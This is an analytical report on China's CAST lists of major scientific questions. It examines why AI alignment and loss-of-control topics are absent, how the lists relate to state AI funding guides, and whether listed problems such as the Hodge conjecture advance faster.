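No known title covers *alignment*, *loss of control* or *catastrophic misuse*, which are prominent subjects in international discussions of AI risk. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. Catastrophic misuse includes using AI to develop biological weapons or attack power grids. The 2026 list has the most AI entries of any year, and several are about developing machines that act with less human direction, but no title is about how people would keep control of them.

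The simplest explanation is that Chinese scientists and officials give these subjects low priority. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) offers some support. It finds that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety, but their immediate priority has been innovation for economic growth.

The format of the lists may also play a part. Proposers submit a single question and a short text on CAST's template, which suits bounded technical problems with an established research community, such as those in cryptography. They are also asked to choose a discipline from a 2009 national classification, drawn up when alignment was hardly a field. However, proposers can write "other" for a frontier question, and CAST has accepted questions as broad as how intelligence arises in AI systems, so "How can people supervise AI systems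 that are more capable than they are?" would have fitted the template.

The small pool of nominations since 2025 matters more. The 90 nominations that year covered ten fields, according to CGTN's *China releases list of top science, engineering challenges*, so information technology had perhaps nine. For alignment to make the list, one of those nine would have had to be about it and then win a vote. Its absence from any one year's list is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think. Its absence over nine years, most of them under the older and broader procedure, is stronger evidence, although CAST's published lists would not show an unsuccessful proposal.

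Another possibility is that Chinese experts raise these risks in other bodies. In February 2025 some of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe catastrophic risk as its core focus. Its members include Tsinghua University, where Wang works, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, though some members do, for example by checking whether a model will help users make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports the association mostly to gain a part in global discussions.

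Individual scientists have been more outspoken. In April 2026 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, met foreign colleagues in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the participants signed a statement warning that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The statement also called for joint action against biological misuse.

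Chinese officials have also taken up AI safety. The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported on 10 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Two weeks later it covered version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee. Both reports came after the July 2026 list, so neither development can explain what the list contains.

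These activities make it hard to argue from CAST's lists that China as a whole ignores frontier risks, but they do not fully explain the gap in the lists. AI security also has its own standards, journals and specialists, yet CAST still chose Wang's question. Diplomats and regulators can agree that people must stay in control of AI, but they still need researchers to find out how, and CAST's frontier category is meant for open problems of that kind.

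## How are the lists used, and what do they show about Chinese research priorities?

CAST wants the lists to influence what Chinese scientists work on. The lists carry no budget, so any influence has to come from the attention an entry attracts. The stated aim in July 2026, according to Dai, was to set up a "wind vane" (风向标) for original and disruptive research. In Chinese the word also means a signal that other people follow, like "bellwether" in English.

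CAST (2023) linked the exercise more explicitly to politics, presenting it as a response to Xi Jinping's instruction that research should be "problem-oriented" and to his four directions for Chinese science: the world frontier, the economy, major national needs, and people's lives and health. The final goal was for China to become self-reliant in science and technology sooner.

According to the same announcement, some member societies publish lists of questions for their own fields. Member societies have also organised academic meetings, policy advice, popular explanations and joint research around CAST's entries. CAST gave no names or results, so it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. CAST also publishes the questions in its journal *Science and Technology Review*. The engine society attached the 2023 list to its next call for proposals, where members could see which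 questions had succeeded.

For most participants, the main effect may come from preparing questions, before CAST publishes anything. In the first six years, more than 150 organisations recommended 3,362 questions, and CAST listed 189. Even the unlisted questions required someone to write down what a field does not know and why it matters, and colleagues to argue about it.

Four state funding guides for AI, from 2020, 2022 and 2026, do not mention CAST or its questions, so they offer no sign that funders take notice of the lists or that a listed AI question helps a researcher win a grant.

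### Do listed problems get solved sooner?

A South China Morning Post story that The Star carried in July 2024 made the stronger claim that research areas often progress significantly after CAST lists them, and that researchers resolve some of the questions within a year or two. Its three specific examples come from the 2023 industrial questions, which CAST announced on 22 October that year.

One question was how to use carbon-fibre composites in future ultra-high-speed trains. In June 2024 China unveiled a carbon-fibre passenger train, but it was a metro train with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour. Another question was how to build energy bases of ten million kilowatts in the desert and transmit the power safely. The story cited a wind and solar plant of 16 million kilowatts in Inner Mongolia, which opened at the end of 2023. That was only ten weeks after the list came out, so work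 on the plant must have begun well before then. The third question was how to turn polluted waste salt from chemical plants into something valuable. Early in 2024, officials in Jiangsu province announced a method that removes nearly 30 pollutants from the salt, which is a step towards using it.

These are real advances, but a journalist looking for progress chose the three from a list of 29. None concerns AI. The story also includes no comparison with problems that CAST did not list.

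Listed questions would probably come out ahead even in a complete count, because fields that are already moving are more likely to be chosen. CAST's template requires proposers to describe the latest progress, which is easier in a field that has made some. Suppose that 20% of all proposals come from fast-moving fields, and that proposals from these fields have a 60% chance of a visible advance within two years, against 10% for the others. If the experts prefer fast-moving fields, so that these make up 70% of the list, 45% of listed questions would see an advance, compared with 20% of all proposals, even if the list had no influence on research.

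A better test would compare questions that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a later difference in papers, grants or products could reasonably be attributed to the listing. Researchers would need CAST's vote counts and rejected proposals, and would have to pool data from several years because only a handful of questions are near the cutoff in any one year.

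### The Hodge conjecture as a check

One frontier question on the July 2026 list is simply "the Hodge conjecture", for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. This entry allows a small test because it had little time to benefit from publicity.

The conjecture is about shapes that polynomial equations define over the complex numbers. Mathematicians describe the holes of every dimension in such a shape with algebraic objects called cohomology classes. Some classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. According to the conjecture, every class that passes a certain test from calculus is a combination of classes from these smaller shapes, with fractions allowed as coefficients.

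Research on the subject was already advancing before CAST listed it. Much of the recent work concerns *abelian varieties*, which generalise the surface of a doughnut to higher dimensions and have a rule for adding their points. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026) explains that earlier theorems had reduced the conjecture for abelian varieties of up to five dimensions to one special kind of class in dimension four. The mathematician Eyal Markman dealt with those classes in a 2025 paper, and *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (2026) builds on that paper.

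The next advance came within months of the listing and concerned abelian varieties with complex multiplication ("CM"), which have unusually many symmetries and can have any number of dimensions. At the end of August, Hörmann (2026), in *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type*, set out what a proof for them still lacked. In September, Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, reported that the American company OpenAI was close to a result on the conjecture. By late November, OpenAI had proved the CM case. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* points out that, through an older theorem, this proof also settles the Tate conjecture, a related problem, for all abelian varieties over finite number systems.

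Mathematicians have not yet absorbed the proof. Dongryul Kim, a London researcher whose own work the proof simplified, was glad the problem was solved but did not know whether anyone understood the solution. The Russian newspaper Vek (2026) quoted his comments to the Financial Times in *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ*.

The full Hodge conjecture still seems to have been open in early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but does not mention a solution to the Hodge conjecture.

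CAST listed the Hodge conjecture in July, and a major special case was resolved by November. By the newspaper's standard, this is another success for CAST, but the conjecture had been famous for decades, and nothing suggests that OpenAI took it from a Chinese list. CAST's experts may have recognised that progress was likely soon, which would make the list useful as a forecast even if it had no effect on the research.

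### Which came first, the money or the list?

For AI, the dates of state funding programmes provide a more direct check on whether CAST's questions steered research money. If they did, programmes on a subject should appear after CAST listed it. The 2022 question on trustworthy, reliable and interpretable AI is a good test because two large funders supported research on the same problems.

One was the "New Generation AI" megaproject, a national programme run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its draft guide for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, already includes a task on the theory of AI *anquan*. Applicants were to develop formal verification methods, which check mathematically that a system behaves within specified limits. The methods had to work on at least three common kinds of deep-learning model with a million parameters or more. Other tasks in the draft call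 for explainable machine learning.

The second funder was the National Natural Science Foundation, through its research plan on explainable, general AI. The plan's 2022 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, includes a topic called "safe and reliable next-generation AI", which covers malicious inputs, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, and data unlike what a model was trained on. The foundation planned to fund 20 to 25 exploratory projects at about 800,000 yuan each and six to eight larger ones at about 3 million yuan each, for a total of about 34–44 million yuan in direct costs across the whole plan that year.

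The Ministry of Science and Technology (2022) then budgeted 472 million yuan for 16 tasks in the megaproject's own guide for 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*. Only part of that sum was for trustworthy AI, since the tasks also include steelmaking, container ports and crop disasters, but several address the CAST question. The ministry wanted teams to make foundation models, another term for large models, easier to interpret and 20% more trustworthy. It also commissioned a legal study of trustworthy AI, covering the transparency, fairness, controllability and accountability of algorithms. The study had to produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards and reports.

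The megaproject's draft preceded the CAST question by two years. The foundation accepted applications from 16 to 23 June 2022, and CAST released its list in late June, so the foundation had settled its topics before the list came out. Only the ministry's 2022 guide, issued on 12 August, came later, and the list probably had little influence on it because the ministry had planned work on explainability and *anquan* since 2020.

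Other subjects follow the same order:

| Subject | CAST entry | Earlier funding task | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that combine memory and computing | 2022 | Brain-like chips that store and process information together | Megaproject draft, 2020 |
| Low-energy AI | 2023 | Analogue AI chips with targets for energy efficiency | Ministry, 2022 |
| Cryptography for AI security | 2025 | Provably secure ways to protect private data in deep learning | Foundation, 2022 |
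| Large models | 2026 | Foundation models with at least 100 billion parameters | Ministry, 2022 |

In the last two rows, the funders took up the topic first. The foundation had offered money for provably secure methods, including deep learning on encrypted data, three years before Wang Xiaoyun's proposal. The ministry planned up to eight projects on foundation models in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. The term "large model" did not appear in a CAST title until four years later.

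Brain-inspired computing and emotional interaction with machines are exceptions. CAST listed both in 2018, and the megaproject's 2020 draft has tasks on them. However, the government's 2017 AI development plan, which the megaproject's guides cite as their basis, had already named brain-inspired computing.

This doesn't prove that CAST copies the funders, because their guides are so broad that almost any AI question could be matched to an earlier task. The overlap more likely arises because the same senior scientists advise the ministry, review grants and vote on CAST's list. Still, the dates make it hard to argue that CAST's AI questions brought these subjects to the state's attention.

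### The 2026 list beside the 2026 megaproject

The megaproject's guide for 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, is dated only by year, so the comparison for that year is about subject matter. The guide contains six tasks, all aimed at using AI to do science.

The largest task is for *scientific agents*, AI programs that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The programme will support up to 18 projects in nine areas, including chemistry, drug development and quantum technology. The agents should complete at least 95% of the main tasks in their field, attract 30,000 users among researchers and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs. Applicants have to find four yuan from other sources for each yuan from the state.

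Other tasks would supply these agents with data and computing power, and one deals with "scientific hallucinations", such as invented references, reversed cause and effect, and experiments that nobody could carry out. Three teams will compete to build tools that detect at least 90% of false citations and reduce the average hallucination rate by at least 15%.

CAST's 2026 list overlaps little with this programme. Both include agents, but those on CAST's list run 6G networks. The programme's six tasks don't cover the list's space robots, simulated brains or orbiting computing centres, and the list has no entry on AI scientists or false outputs. The closest match is the list's engineering question on designing food ingredients with AI, which resembles one of the programme's applications.

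The difference is partly because the guide covers only the first batch of public projects for 2026, and the state may well fund robots and space computing elsewhere. The two documents also have different purposes. The megaproject's managers need parts that fit into one system, so their tasks depend on each other, while CAST collects questions from people in ten fields who have no reason to coordinate.

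### A list that starts from papers and patents

The Chinese Academy of Engineering has published another annual selection, *Engineering Fronts*, since 2017. Its aims, which are close to CAST's, are to help guide research, industry and policy. According to Xinhua's *China unveils report highlighting 2025 global engineering fronts* (2026), the latest edition has 94 research fronts and 95 development fronts in nine fields. The total of 189 equals the number of questions CAST listed in its first six years.

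The academy begins with data on papers and patents, while CAST begins with people who each argue for a question. For the academy's research fronts, analysts look for groups of heavily cited papers that other papers tend to cite together, which suggests a shared problem. For the development fronts, they look for clusters of similar patents. Experts then merge, reject and add topics.

The two methods have different biases. Citations take time to accumulate, so the academy's method can miss a problem on which few people have published, and it favours crowded subjects. CAST's method can pick up a neglected problem if one persuasive scientist cares about it, but it leaves out subjects without such an advocate, probably including large models, however many papers appear on them.

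The academy's data also provide some evidence that at least part of the increase in AI entries on CAST's list reflects a real change. The first trend in the 2025 report is the closer integration of AI with engineering, and CAST's new nomination procedure could not have affected that finding.

### State priorities, expert opinion or competition between fields?

Foreign readers have interpreted the lists differently. Georgetown's CSET translated the 2023 announcement about five weeks after it appeared. Its introduction describes CAST as run by the Communist Party and the entries as "China's outstanding S&T issues and challenges", so a reader could easily take them for official priorities. The story in The Star described the 2024 entries as the 30 areas that had received the most attention from Chinese research and industry groups. This also overstates what the lists show, since CAST's experts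 voted on proposals and did not measure attention.

The lists' AI entries mostly do not match the state's AI spending, which suggests that the lists are not a statement of state priorities. Large models appeared late, and scientific agents, the main subject of the 2026 guide, are absent. Political influence is clearer in wording such as "AI+" and "independently controllable", and in the criterion of strategic significance. Party leadership presumably also limits which questions can appear, but many questions fit within those limits, and policy does not explain why CAST chose digital humans rather than language models in 2024.

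The lists have more plausibly represented the views of China's scientific elite since 2025, when eminent scientists took over the nominations. Even so, a nominator usually represents one specialty, as Wang did for cryptography. The 23 judges could approve only what others had submitted to them, and they were not asked to name the most important problems in AI.

Competition between fields explains more of the AI entries, at least until 2024. Both known AI entries that year, on emotional digital figures and graphics processors, came from the image and graphics society, which had an obvious interest in those subjects. The 2025 frontier questions still seem to have been shared out among fields, with eight of the ten fields represented and one place for AI. Competition between fields explains the 2026 questions less well, since AI and computing took three of the ten frontier places. The judges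 may have become more willing to favour one field, or more nominators may have found an AI question in their own fields.

An analyst who wants to know what the Chinese state will pay for in AI should start with the funding guides, which have budgets, deadlines and targets. CAST's lists are better evidence of which problems Chinese specialists think they can present to other scientists as nationally important.
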